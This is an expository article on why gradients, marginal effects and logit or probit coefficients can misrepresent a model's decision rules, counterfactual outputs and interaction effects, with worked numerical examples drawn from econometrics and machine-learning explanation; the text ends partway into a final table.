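# When local derivatives mislead about a model's decision rules and counterfactual behaviour

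## What a derivative says about a model

A statistical or machine-learning model is a function, a fixed procedure that turns input numbers into an output number. A credit model, for example, turns an applicant's income, debts and age into a score. The model's derivative with respect to income is the rate at which the score changes when a particular applicant's income changes by a tiny amount. Analysts use derivatives to explain single predictions, to rank inputs by importance, and to check whether a model depends on something it should ignore.

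People often read a derivative as the rule the model follows, or as a forecast of what the model would output if an applicant earned ten thousand dollars more. Both readings are correct for some models and badly wrong for others. Econometricians ran into this problem with logit and probit models, where they call the derivative of a predicted probability a marginal effect. The problem has since appeared in work on image classifiers and language models.

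### Gradients and finite differences

A model maps an input x to an output f(x). When x is a single number, the derivative f'(x) is the value that the ratio (f(x+h) − f(x))/h approaches as h shrinks towards zero. On a graph, it is the slope of the tangent at x. A model with many inputs has a partial derivative for each one, defined by the same limit when only that input changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives at one point (Blondel and Roulet, 2024, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*).

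A finite difference is the exact change in the output when an input moves by a stated amount, f(x+h) − f(x). Numerical analysts usually take a very small h and divide by it to estimate the derivative. Here we want the change itself, and h can be as large as the question requires.

*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function f(x1, x2) = ln(x1) + x1·x2 − sin(x2), whose value at the point (2, 5) is 11.65. The partial derivative with respect to x1 is 1/x1 + x2, or 5.5 at that point. The partial derivative with respect to x2 is x1 − cos(x2), or about 1.72, so the gradient is (5.5, 1.72). Increasing x1 from 2 to 3 while holding x2 at 5 raises the output by 5.41, slightly less than the slope of 5.5.

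### The remainder

Taylor's theorem accounts for the gap. For a function of one input with a second derivative,

f(x+h) = f(x) + f'(x)h + R, where R = ½ f''(c)h² for some point c between x and x+h.

The first two terms form a straight line through the starting point. The remainder, R, is the difference between the new output and the line's value. Its size depends on the curvature, which the second derivative f'' measures, and on the square of the step length. Where the curvature is roughly constant, a step ten times as long leaves a remainder about a hundred times as large.

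For the function f(x) = x², the remainder can contain the entire change in output. The slope is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, but moving x from 0 to 3 increases the output by 9. An analyst who used the slope at 0 as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that x makes no difference there.

| Move | Slope times distance | Exact change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
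| 0 to 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 1 to 4 | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so the remainder is h² wherever the move begins, but its share of the total change depends on the starting point. Starting from 1, the slope predicts the right direction and 6 of the 15 units of change, while starting from 0 it predicts no change.

With a known limit on curvature, the slope can be used to bound how much the output changes over a given move. If |f''| never exceeds M between the two points, the remainder is at most ½Mh², and the direction of the change is certain for any move shorter than 2|f'(x)|/M. For example, if the slope is 2 and M is 0.5, a move of 1 must raise the output by between 1.75 and 2.25, but a move of 8 could raise it by anything from 0 to 32. The gradient does not include M, and gradient-based explanations seldom report it.

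When a model has several inputs, the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, describes its curvature. The diagonal entries describe how the slope for each input changes as that input varies. The other entries describe how the slope for one input changes as a different input varies. The gradient includes neither kind of entry.

### Networks and backpropagation

A neural network is a function built from layers. In the standard form that Blondel and Roulet describe, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Without the nonlinear functions, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, and its gradient would be the same everywhere.

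The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a popular choice for the nonlinear step. It returns max(u, 0), which is the input u when u is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below. The function has a kink at zero, so it has no derivative there, and software uses a value set by convention.

A classifier computes one raw score for each class, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

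Backpropagation computes the gradient of such a function. It first runs the network forward and stores the intermediate values. It then works back from the output, multiplying the slopes of successive steps together, as the chain rule requires, and adding the results wherever a quantity affects the output by more than one route. In the two-input example above, x2 acts through the product x1·x2, with a slope of 2, and through −sin(x2), with a slope of about −0.28, which add up to the 1.72 given earlier. At a ReLU, the backward pass multiplies by 1 if the unit's input was positive and by 0 otherwise. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose inputs were 1, 0, −1 and −10. Gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above, and the ReLU passes back the 0.4 and sets the other three to 0.

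Engineers mostly use backpropagation to compute slopes with respect to the weights, which they need for training. As Baydin and colleagues note, the same backward pass can also compute slopes with respect to the inputs, which are the ones that matter for explanation.

### Decision rules and counterfactual behaviour

A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to decisions across all the inputs an audit covers. An intervention sets an input or an internal value of the model to a specified level and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Counterfactual behaviour is what the model would output under an intervention.

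Suppose a lender computes a score of 0.02 times income in thousands of dollars, minus 0.4, and approves every application that scores at least 0.5. The decision rule is to approve incomes of 45 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 scores 0.2 and is refused. Setting her income to 40 is an intervention, and the model's counterfactual behaviour is to refuse her again. If her income is set to 50, the model approves her. These are facts about the model. If she really took a better-paid job, her debts and employment record might change too, and the model would then receive different inputs.

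A "counterfactual explanation" is only one point of a model's counterfactual behaviour. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the closest input that receives the opposite decision, which for this applicant is an income of 45.

The lender's decision, coded as 0 for refusal and 1 for approval, is 0 for incomes below 45 and 1 for incomes of 45 or more. Its derivative is zero at every income except 45, where it does not exist. The same is true of any yes/no decision that depends on a cut-off, apart from contrived cases. It is also true of decision trees, which sort cases into groups through a series of threshold questions and give every case in a group the same output. Günther and colleagues show that the gradient of such a tree is zero with probability 1 for a randomly chosen case, so the gradient carries no usable information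 about the predictions.

Analysts avoid this problem by differentiating the score that the decision is based on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one symbol for the predicted class and another for the probability or raw score of a class, and takes the gradient of the second. This is sensible, but it answers a different question. The lender's score has a slope of 0.02 per thousand dollars at every income, so the slope doesn't show that refusals turn into approvals at $45,000. A second lender could cube the score and move the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.125. Every applicant would get the same decision as before, yet the slope at an income of $30,000 would fall from 0.02 to 0.0024. With several inputs, cubing the score would multiply all the slopes at a given point by the same factor, changing their sizes but preserving their ratios.

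The meaning of a gradient also depends on which score the analyst differentiates. *Saliency Maps* contains the usual reading of a pixel's gradient, which is that a positive value means brightening the pixel would raise the predicted probability of the class. For a small enough change, this is correct if the analyst differentiated the probability, but many recipes differentiate the raw score, and then it can be wrong. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, for example, brightening a pixel might raise the first class's raw score at a rate of 1 and the second's at a rate of 3. The first class's raw-score gradient is then positive, but its probability falls at a rate of 0.5, because softmax probabilities depend on the differences between scores.

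### Why gradients are popular

Analysts use gradients in large part because they take little computation. Estimating a gradient over P inputs by finite differences takes P + 1 runs of the model, one at the starting point and one for each input. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all of them in a single backward pass, and Blondel and Roulet put the total computation, including the forward run, at roughly twice that of running the model. Baur and Strassen proved that the smallest arithmetic circuit for the gradient of a polynomial is at most five times the size of the smallest circuit for the polynomial itself, however many inputs there are.

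Baydin and colleagues timed finite differences and the backward method on a formula for the free energy of a mixture of fluids. With 8 inputs, computing the gradient by finite differences took 6.9 times as long as evaluating the formula once, and the backward method took 2.2 times as long. With 50 inputs, the ratios were 28.6 and 2.0.

The backward method's advantage depends on the model having many more inputs than outputs. As a rule of thumb, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recommends differentiating backwards when inputs outnumber outputs and forwards when outputs outnumber inputs. The backward method also needs memory to store the intermediate values.

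Gradients are also convenient. Wang and colleagues point out that they can be computed for any trained network without changing the model, and that they can naturally be interpreted as the coefficients of a local linear approximation.

An auditor may not need all P + 1 runs, which are required only to test every input. Two runs show exactly how the model's output changes when income rises from 30 to 50. Finite differences also require only the ability to run the model, whereas backpropagation needs access to its internals. Saving computation is therefore a strong reason to use backpropagation for a map of 150,000 pixel values, but a weak one for a few questions about named inputs.

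### When the derivative is exactly right

For a linear model, the second derivatives and the remainder are all zero. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) includes a two-input example in which the output is the first input minus the second. At the point (1, −1), the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1) there and at every other point. If both inputs increase by 3, the gradient predicts a change of 3 − 3 = 0, which is correct. The prediction and gradient at a single point determine the entire function for a linear score, and together with the cut-off they determine the decision rule.

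The derivative is also exact, by definition, for infinitesimal changes in any differentiable model. The gradient gives the direction of the tiny adjustment that would raise the output fastest. Every step of training uses this kind of information, which helps to explain why gradients work so well there.

Between these two cases, how much a derivative reveals depends on how quickly the slope can change. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions, on a random sample of inputs, that the model's output at the explained point had left open. By this definition, gradients are informative for linear functions, but not at all for differentiable functions in general, or even for functions whose steepness has a known ceiling. To prove this, they take any function that fits the known prediction and bend it inside a tiny neighbourhood of the explained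 point until its slope there has the required value, leaving the outputs at all the sample points unchanged. Gradients become informative again once there is a limit on how fast the gradient itself can change, as M provided above. ReLU networks have no such limit, since their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. An analyst who can show that the gradient is stable around the explained point still learns something about that neighbourhood.

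Even very small wiggles can make a derivative misleading. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. For a jagged function like this one, a finite difference over a distance of 1 measures the trend, whereas the derivative measures the wiggle.

Even in a smooth function, a derivative can mispredict the effect of a large change, as it did for x² between 0 and 3. Some attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, address this by combining slopes along a path of inputs. The same problem affects gradient estimates of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers replace a value inside a network with its value from another input, and the replacement can be far from the original.

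Changing several inputs at once introduces another error. For the earlier two-input function at (2, 5), raising x1 by 1 adds 5.41 to the output, and raising x2 by 1 adds 1.32. Raising both adds 7.73, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate effects because of the product x1·x2. Even exact finite differences miss this interaction if the analyst moves only one input at a time.

A correctly calculated derivative can describe a change that cannot happen. A yes/no input, such as whether an applicant has ever defaulted, has no values between 0 and 1, so a slope at 0 describes a fractional default that no applicant could have. Other inputs cannot change alone. An applicant's total debt includes her mortgage, and the partial derivative for the mortgage, though also correct, holds that total fixed, so it describes a rise in the mortgage offset by an equal fall in her other debts.

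## Slopes and probabilities in logit and probit models

Logit and probit models predict the probability of a yes/no outcome, such as whether a borrower repays or a citizen votes. Both compute an index, u = b0 + b1·x1 + … + bk·xk, which is a sum of the inputs weighted by the model's coefficients b. They then convert the index into a probability with an S-shaped curve, p = F(u). Because the index is linear, any gap between the change predicted from a slope and the actual change in probability comes only from the curve F, which has a simple formula.

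*Behind the Curve* (Hanmer and Kalkan 2013) derives the curve from an unobserved propensity. Each person has a propensity u + ε, where u is the index and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. The outcome is "yes" when the propensity is above zero, so the probability of a yes is the probability that ε is greater than −u. If ε follows a logistic distribution, this probability is F(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and the model is a logit. If ε follows a normal distribution, it is Φ(u), the cumulative normal curve, and the model is a probit. Both curves pass through 0.5 at an index of zero and flatten towards 0 and 1.

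### The marginal effect

By the chain rule, the marginal effect of an input is its coefficient times the slope of the curve, b·F'(u). For the logit model,

F'(u) = e^(−u)/(1 + e^(−u))² = p(1 − p),

so the marginal effect is b·p(1 − p). It peaks at b/4, when p is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the probit model, F' is the bell-shaped normal density, which peaks at about 0.4. This is the basis of a rule of thumb in *Very simple marginal effects in some discrete choice models*: when the average outcome is between 0.4 and 0.6, divide a logit coefficient by 4 or multiply a probit coefficient by 0.4. The two rules give similar answers because logit coefficients are about 1.6 times as large as probit coefficients. Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, trace that ratio to the different standard deviations that the two models assume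 for ε.

Suppose an input has a coefficient of 2 in a logit model.

| Starting probability | Change in input | Slope times distance | Exact change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.381 |
| 0.98 | +1 | +0.039 | +0.017 |
| 0.98 | −1 | −0.039 | −0.111 |
| 0.98 | −3 | −0.118 | −0.872 |

When the probability starts at 0.5, the slope overstates the change because the curve flattens as the probability rises. When it starts at 0.98, the slope understates a decrease because the curve gets steeper as the probability falls. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to an index of 3.89, and a three-unit decrease takes the index to −2.11, across the steep middle of the curve.

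The slope of the probability can badly mislead someone who wants to know when a decision would change. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.5. An applicant at 0.98 is 0.48 above the cut-off, and dividing 0.48 by the slope of 0.039 suggests that the input could fall by 12 units before the lender refused her. But a probability of 0.5 corresponds to an index of zero, and her index is 3.89 and falls by 2 for each unit, so she would reach the cut-off after a fall of only 1.95 units. The second calculation is exact because the index has the same slope everywhere.

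### Summarising many slopes

A coefficient produces a different marginal effect at each predicted probability, so researchers need a summary. The average marginal effect is the mean of the slopes for everyone in the sample. The marginal effect at the means is the slope for an imaginary person whose inputs all equal the sample averages. Researchers can also calculate the effect at chosen values, such as those of a 30-year-old with no debts.

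These summaries can differ considerably. Suppose the coefficient is again 2, and half the people in a population have a probability of 0.5 while the other half have 0.98. Their slopes are 0.5 and 0.039, so the average marginal effect is 0.270. Their indexes are 0 and 3.89, so a person with average inputs has an index of 1.95, a probability of 0.875 and a slope of 0.219. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, also mentions the slope at the average probability, which here is 0.385 at a probability of 0.74. None of these three figures is close to the slope of either group.

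Hanmer and Kalkan argue for averaging over the observed cases. They point out that political scientists collect samples to represent the electorates and legislatures they have theories about, not a person with the average value of every variable. Such a person may be impossible. In the 2004 American National Election Study, a large survey of voters, the mean age was 47 but the mean of age squared was 2,528, which corresponds to an age of about 50, so setting both variables to their means gives the same person two different ages.

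Few researchers followed this advice at the time. Hanmer and Kalkan reviewed articles from 2006 in three leading political science journals and found that, of those using these models, 68% reported effects for an average case and 1% averaged over observed cases.

They then fitted a probit model of the 2004 vote between George W. Bush and John Kerry. The average case was a 48-year-old white woman, politically independent and moderate, with an associate's degree and an income of $45,000 to $50,000. No one in the survey matched the full description. Changing her view of the economy from "stayed the same" to "somewhat worse" moved her probability of voting for Bush by 17 percentage points. The same change moved the probability by an average of 4 points across the actual respondents.

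They also report that the average predicted probability of a Bush vote was 51%, which matched the official result, while the predicted probability for the average case was 60%. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average prediction from a logit model with a constant term always equals the share of yes outcomes in its sample, and a probit model's comes very close. The match mainly shows that the sample resembled the electorate.

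A stronger argument comes from their simulations, where they knew the true model. Omitting a relevant input that was unrelated to the others lowered the estimated effect of a second input at the means from 0.400 to about 0.303, but left its average effect at about 0.230. Averaging helped less when the inputs were correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two, the average effect was too high by 0.082, and the effect at the means by 0.136.

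But the average marginal effect is still an average of slopes. In the population split between 0.5 and 0.98, it is 0.270, while a one-unit increase raises the probability by 0.199 on average and a one-unit decrease lowers it by 0.246. Gelman and Pardoe (2007), in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, avoid this problem by using finite differences. They change one input from one value to another, hold the person's other inputs fixed, and divide the change in the prediction by the change in the input. They then average the results over the data and the uncertainty in the model's coefficients. They give more weight to pairs of values from people whose other inputs are similar, which keeps the average close to changes that could plausibly happen.

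Two of their hypothetical examples show that the effect at the means can be too large or too small. In the first, most people are near the flat ends of the curve, but their average is in the steep middle. Switching a yes/no input on raises the probability by 0.24 at the average but by only 0.03 for a typical person. In the second, the average is on a flat part of the curve while many people are on the steep part, and the increase is 0.03 at the average and 0.11 across the sample.

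Gelman and Pardoe applied their method to a logit model of prison sentences for 8,446 convicted felons in 39 US counties. Detention after being charged had a coefficient of 1.9, and a previous stay in state prison had a coefficient of 1.7. However, the average change in the probability of prison was smaller for detention (0.23) than for the previous stay (0.29). The model let effects vary between counties, partly through product terms, so a single coefficient did not capture an input's whole effect. Product terms can also make an effect positive for some people and negative for others, so that the effects cancel out in the average. For such cases, Gelman and Pardoe suggest taking the square root of the average squared effect.

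An average effect isn't enough to show how changing an input would alter the model's output for one person. An applicant who disputes a refusal needs the output calculated from her own values, with the disputed input changed by the amount in dispute.

### Why coefficients have no fixed scale

Researchers often compare coefficients instead, either between groups or before and after adding an input. Mood explains why this fails. The propensity behind a yes/no outcome has no unit of measurement. If it equals β·x + σ·ε, multiplying it by any positive number changes none of the outcomes, so we can estimate only the ratio β/σ from the data. Software fixes the standard deviation of the unexplained part at 1 for probit and about 1.81 for logit. The reported coefficient is then β/σ, which grows whenever the model explains more of the outcome, even if β stays the same.

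For example, suppose a course raises every student's index for passing an exam by 2. Half the students start with an index of −2 and half with an index of 2, and a lottery decides who takes the course. The course raises the weaker students' chance of passing from 0.119 to 0.500 and the stronger students' from 0.881 to 0.982. A logit model that includes the starting level gives the course a coefficient of 2. A model that omits it fits only the overall pass rates, 0.500 without the course and 0.741 with it, and gives a coefficient of 1.05. The lottery rules out confounding, so the coefficient drops only because the scale changes. The average rise in probability is 0.241 in both models.

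Many fields report the same result as an odds ratio. The odds of passing are p/(1 − p), which equals e^u in a logit model, so adding 2 to the index multiplies the odds by e², or 7.39. The odds ratio is therefore 7.39 among the weaker students and among the stronger ones, but 2.86 among all students together. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. According to *Marginal and conditional summary measures* (2025), when other inputs affect the outcome, the odds ratio for the whole population is almost always closer to 1 (no effect) than the odds ratio at fixed values of those inputs. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows how this affects meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. Two trials, each in a uniform population, can have the same odds ratio while a population that mixes the two has a different one.

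Mood measured the effect of scale in simulated data with two uncorrelated inputs, x1 and x2. She fitted one model with x1 alone and another with both, first for an outcome that occurred in 50% of cases and then for one that occurred in 14%. The table gives the results for x1.

| Outcome rate | Inputs in the model | Coefficient | Average marginal effect | Marginal effect at the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
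| 50% | x1 | 0.626 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| 50% | x1 and x2 | 1.005 | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| 14% | x1 | 0.692 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| 14% | x1 and x2 | 1.002 | 0.078 | 0.044 |

Adding x2 raised the coefficient by 61% in the first dataset and 45% in the second, while the average marginal effect barely changed. The marginal effect at the means rose in one dataset and fell in the other. Norton and Dowd explain why the average is stable. More unexplained variation shrinks the coefficient, which lowers the marginal effect, but it also moves predicted probabilities towards 0.5, where the curve is steepest, which raises it. In a logit model, the reduction is larger for probabilities between about 0.176 and 0.823 and the increase is larger outside that range, so the two tend to cancel across a varied sample.

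The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If school grades have a larger coefficient in one country than in another, grades may matter more there, or the model may have less unexplained variation. Average marginal effects are a common alternative, and Mood lists them as comparable across groups, but they depend on where each group is on the curve. With the same logit coefficient of 2, the average marginal effect is 0.5 for a group at a probability of 0.5 and 0.039 for a group at 0.98. The probability does respond less in the second group, but that doesn't show that the groups follow different rules.

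### Remedies for the scale problem

One remedy is to divide each coefficient by the estimated standard deviation of the propensity. For Mood's 50% dataset, this turns 0.626 and 1.005 into about 0.33 and 0.35. The method works for comparing models fitted to the same sample, but not for comparing groups, because the difference in their unexplained variation remains unknown. The sociologist Paul Allison proposed a test for groups in 1999, but it requires assuming that at least one input has the same true effect in both. Other models estimate the unexplained variation with a separate equation. As Mood notes, that variation cannot be separated from the effects themselves using yes/no data, so these models require a different assumption instead.

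A simpler option is the linear probability model, which fits a straight line directly to outcomes coded 0 and 1. In Mood's simulations, its coefficients matched the average marginal effects from logit almost exactly, for outcome rates from 50% to 98%. However, a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, and it gives everyone the same effect, so it misses the individual differences that the logit curve describes.

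In *Marginal Odds Ratios*, Karlson and Jann (2023) propose keeping the odds ratio but calculating it for the population as a whole, so that omitted inputs no longer distort it arbitrarily. In the exam example, the ratio would be 2.86 whether or not the model included the students' starting level.

Average marginal effects have become common. *Follow or Surpass?* (2026), a study of influence among jazz trumpeters, averages marginal effects over 2,652 pairs of musicians to compare models with different inputs. The journal *Health Services Research* discourages odds ratios, according to instructions reproduced in The Incidental Economist's *HSR Author Instructions Part 2*. It makes an exception for case-control studies because researchers select people by outcome, which makes the sample's probabilities artificial.

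Buis (2015), in a talk also called *Logistic regression*, defended many of the usual comparisons as legitimate. Mood herself writes that neither the population curve nor the curves for separate groups are inherently wrong, since they describe different quantities. The scale problem arises when a researcher treats a coefficient as a measure of β, the effect on the underlying propensity. An auditor examining one finished logit model doesn't have this problem, because the coefficients and the curve are known and the auditor can calculate every output. The problem returns if the auditor compares that model's coefficients with another's. Halving every coefficient, including the constant, would halve the slopes at a cut-off of 0.5 but leave all decisions at that cut-off unchanged.

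### What the sign of a coefficient shows

The sign of a coefficient still gives the direction of the input's effect. F' is positive everywhere, so b·F'(u) always has the same sign as b. As long as the index contains no product terms or higher-order terms such as age squared, raising an input with a positive coefficient raises the probability for every person and for a change of any size. The ratio of two coefficients also equals the ratio of the inputs' marginal effects, so if one input's coefficient is twice another's, its marginal effect is twice as large at every point.

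The guarantee about signs applies only to models with two outcomes. With three or more, a multinomial logit model gives each outcome its own coefficient, measured against a reference outcome. *The analysis of randomized response "ever" and "last year" questions* notes that a negative coefficient does not always mean that the outcome becomes less likely as the input rises. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and an input has coefficients of −1 for B and −3 for C, with A as the reference. As the input rises, C's probability falls so quickly that B's rises, at a rate of 0.15 per unit.

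### A network with readable coefficients

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, designed a neural network whose marginal effects at the means can be read directly from its coefficients. They first standardise the inputs, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is

f(x) = b0 + Σ xj·bj·(1 + gj(x without xj)),

where a neural network supplies the correction gj for each input from the values of all the others. The network's output at zero is subtracted from each correction, so gj is 0 when the other inputs are at their means.

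The partial derivative for xj has two parts. The first is bj·(1 + gj), which equals bj at the means. The second comes from xj's effect on the corrections for the other inputs. Each of its terms is multiplied by one of those inputs, so this part is zero at the means, and the marginal effect there is exactly bj. The design also guarantees that the output is a straight line in xj when all the other inputs are at their means, so bj gives the exact effect of large changes too. In the logit version of the model, the index is linear in xj under the same condition, but the probability is not, because F is a curve.

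Away from the means, bj can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. To test the design, Xu and colleagues generated data from the function 3x1·(1 + tanh(10x2)) − 3x2·(1 + sin(−2x1)), plus noise, and the fitted model recovered the coefficients 3 and −3. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the function when x2 is at its mean, but adds 8.73 when x2 is one standard deviation higher and subtracts 2.73 when x2 is one standard deviation lower. Xu and colleagues call the coefficient a population-level effect, but it is the effect at a single point, so Hanmer and Kalkan's objection to the average case applies here too. They acknowledge that effects at the means can mislead for highly nonlinear functions, and argue that NIMO's separate linear part keeps them meaningful. The coefficient of 3 is meaningful, but it does not show that the effect of x1 changes sign depending on x2.

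On three synthetic datasets, NIMO had mean squared errors of 0.024, 0.197 and 0.380, compared with 1.109, 1.482 and 13.718 for an ordinary network. These datasets favoured NIMO because they had the same form as the model. On real data, its accuracy was broadly similar to that of its competitors. For Boston house prices, access to radial highways had the largest coefficient but ranked only fifth by SHAP, an attribution method that averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

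NIMO cannot learn a term such as x1², because the correction for x1 excludes x1. Xu and colleagues solve this by adding squared inputs as extra columns. The coefficients then lose part of their meaning, because no case can have both an input and its square at their means. A standardised input has a mean of 0, but when the input is 0 its square is also 0, and the mean of the square is 1.

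## Interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another

Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. In a lender's model, for example, a permanent job might add 30 points to the score of an applicant without savings but only 10 points to the score of an applicant with savings. For two inputs that are either off (0) or on (1), the interaction effect is the double difference:

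f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The interaction between two inputs is the effect of switching on the first when the second is on, minus its effect when the second is off. For the lender, it is 10 − 30 = −20. Swapping the two inputs gives the same number.

In a linear regression, analysts allow for an interaction by adding a product term, x1·x2, with coefficient b12. The double difference then equals b12 for everyone. In a logit or probit model, b12 does not give the interaction in predicted probabilities, because the S-shaped curve produces interactions even without a product term. Many researchers still interpret b12 as they would in a linear regression.

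### The cross-derivative

For two continuous inputs, the interaction effect is the rate at which the slope for x1 changes as x2 changes. This is a cross-partial derivative, an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian. Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton published the formula for logit and probit models in 2003, and *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai, 2004) explains it and provides software to calculate it.

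The model is p = F(u), with the index u = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b12·x1·x2 plus the constant and any other inputs. By the chain rule, the slope of the probability with respect to x1 is

(b1 + b12·x2)·F'(u).

The input x2 appears twice in this expression, once in the bracket and once inside u. Differentiating the bracket gives b12·F'(u). Differentiating F'(u) gives F''(u) times the slope of the index with respect to x2, which is b2 + b12·x1. The interaction effect is therefore

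b12·F'(u) + (b1 + b12·x2)·(b2 + b12·x1)·F''(u).

The first part comes from the product term. The second comes from the curvature of F, and it remains when b12 is zero. In a logit model, F'(u) is p(1 − p) and F''(u) is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below 0.5 and negative when p is above 0.5. The table shows the interaction effect when b1 and b2 are both 1 and both inputs start at 0.

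| Starting probability | No product term | Product term with b12 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.096 | +0.128 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.050 |
| 0.8 | −0.096 | −0.064 |

In the middle column, the two inputs interact although the model contains no product term. In the last column, the product term has a positive coefficient, but the interaction effect at a probability of 0.8 is negative. The interaction effect also depends on every other input in the model, because each one changes the index and therefore p. A significance test on b12 therefore does not test whether the interaction effect on the probability is zero.

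If both inputs are yes/no, the interaction effect is the double difference of the predicted probabilities instead of the cross-derivative. If x1 is continuous and x2 is yes/no, it is the slope of the predicted probability with respect to x1 when x2 is yes, minus that slope when x2 is no.

Exponentiating the interaction coefficient b12 in a logistic regression does not make it simple to interpret. Norton and colleagues point out that e^b12 is a ratio of two odds ratios, not a single odds ratio or a ratio of probabilities. If a treatment has an odds ratio of 2 among men and 3 among women, e^b12 is 3/2, or 1.5.

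### Two examples and two surveys of practice

Norton and colleagues applied the formula to data on 12,365 American adults aged 21 to 64 from a national survey of medical spending in 2000. The outcome was whether a person had visited a doctor's office that year, and two-thirds had.

Their first model was a logit with a product term for age and years of education. The product term's z-statistic (its estimate divided by its standard error) was −2.66, and researchers usually call a result significant when this value lies beyond about ±2. The interaction effect averaged −0.00033, so each extra year of education lowered the slope for age by 0.033 percentage points per year of age, on average. Across individuals, the effect ranged from −0.00058 to +0.00016. Among people with a predicted probability near 0.8, it was negative for everyone and mostly significant. Among those near 0.2, it was positive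 for half and negative for the other half, and few of the effects were significant.

The second model was a probit with a product term for being male and being uninsured. The product term was not significant, but the double difference ranged from −0.058 to +0.083, with z-statistics from −5.6 to +5.5. A reader used to linear regression would have concluded from the product term that the two inputs did not interact.

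Few researchers made such calculations. Ai and Norton reviewed 72 articles published in 13 economics journals between 1980 and 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models. By their standard, none interpreted the coefficient correctly. Mize (2019), in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, examined 53 articles from the *American Sociological Review* between 2004 and 2016 and found that 50 judged significance only by the product term's coefficient. In 2018, the journal's editors declared that "the case is closed" and told contributors to stop drawing conclusions about interactions from that coefficient in models of this kind.

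Both surveys count an interpretation as wrong if it does not hold for predicted probabilities. Mize explicitly assumes that probability is the natural scale for a yes/no outcome. But a researcher who cares about the index or the odds can read the coefficient directly, so the surveys' figures show how many authors used the coefficient, but not how many reached a false conclusion about the quantity they had in mind.

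### Greene's objection

The econometrician William Greene accepts the formula but argues, in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* (2010), that tests of partial effects and interaction terms are not necessarily informative. He suggests examining the effects without tests. *Interaction term in a non-linear model* (2017) quotes his general position, which is that researchers should test hypotheses about coefficients and the form of the model while they are building it, and turn to partial effects afterwards, as "implications of the specified and estimated model".

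The example of insurance and sex illustrates the objection. If b12 is zero and both inputs have effects, the interaction effect for continuous inputs is b1·b2·F''(u), which is nonzero for everyone whose probability is not exactly 0.5. A double difference behaves similarly. With enough data, the test will find a significant interaction for nearly everyone. This result shows only that both inputs have effects and that the analyst chose a curve. The software computes all the thousands of z-statistics from one set of estimated coefficients, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

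In his econometrics textbook, Greene divides the cross-derivative into the same two parts and doubts that the second, the curvature part, is an interaction in any economic sense when the model has no product term. He measured both parts in a logit model of doctor visits fitted to 27,326 observations from Germany. The product term for age and education contributed −0.000254 on average and the curvature contributed +0.000063, for a total of −0.000191. Ignoring the curvature overstated the size of the interaction by 33%.

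Greene also traces some errors to statistical packages, which once treated the product of age and education as a separate input and reported a marginal effect for it. That number is only the first part of the formula. It describes a change in the product while age and education both stay the same, which is impossible.

Mize tests average effects. To see whether age affects men's and women's voting differently, he calculates the average change in probability for a given increase in age among the men, does the same for the women, and subtracts one average from the other. The standard error must account for the covariance between the two averages, because both depend on the same coefficients. The test gives one result for the sample instead of a separate result for each individual. It does not resolve Greene's objection, because the difference between the averages can still come entirely from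 the shape of the probability curve.

A reader told the statistician Andrew Gelman that a reviewer had called the cross-derivative the "only" way to test an interaction. Gelman (2013) replied that no single summary fully describes a nonlinear function. Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. A social scientist wants to learn about voters or patients, and the logit curve is her assumption, so an interaction that comes only from the curve is partly a result of that assumption. For an auditor, however, the curve is part of the finished model, and if the lender sets interest rates from the predicted probability, an interaction in that probability affects what applicants pay.

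### What "no interaction" means

In *The Problem with Interactions*, Grossmann (2025) considers an experiment with two treatments, in which 60% of people succeed with neither treatment, 80% with the first alone and 30% with the second alone. He asks what success rate with both treatments would mean that they do not interact, and shows that the answer depends heavily on the choice of curve.

| Model without a product term | Calculation | Success rate with both |
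|---|---|---|
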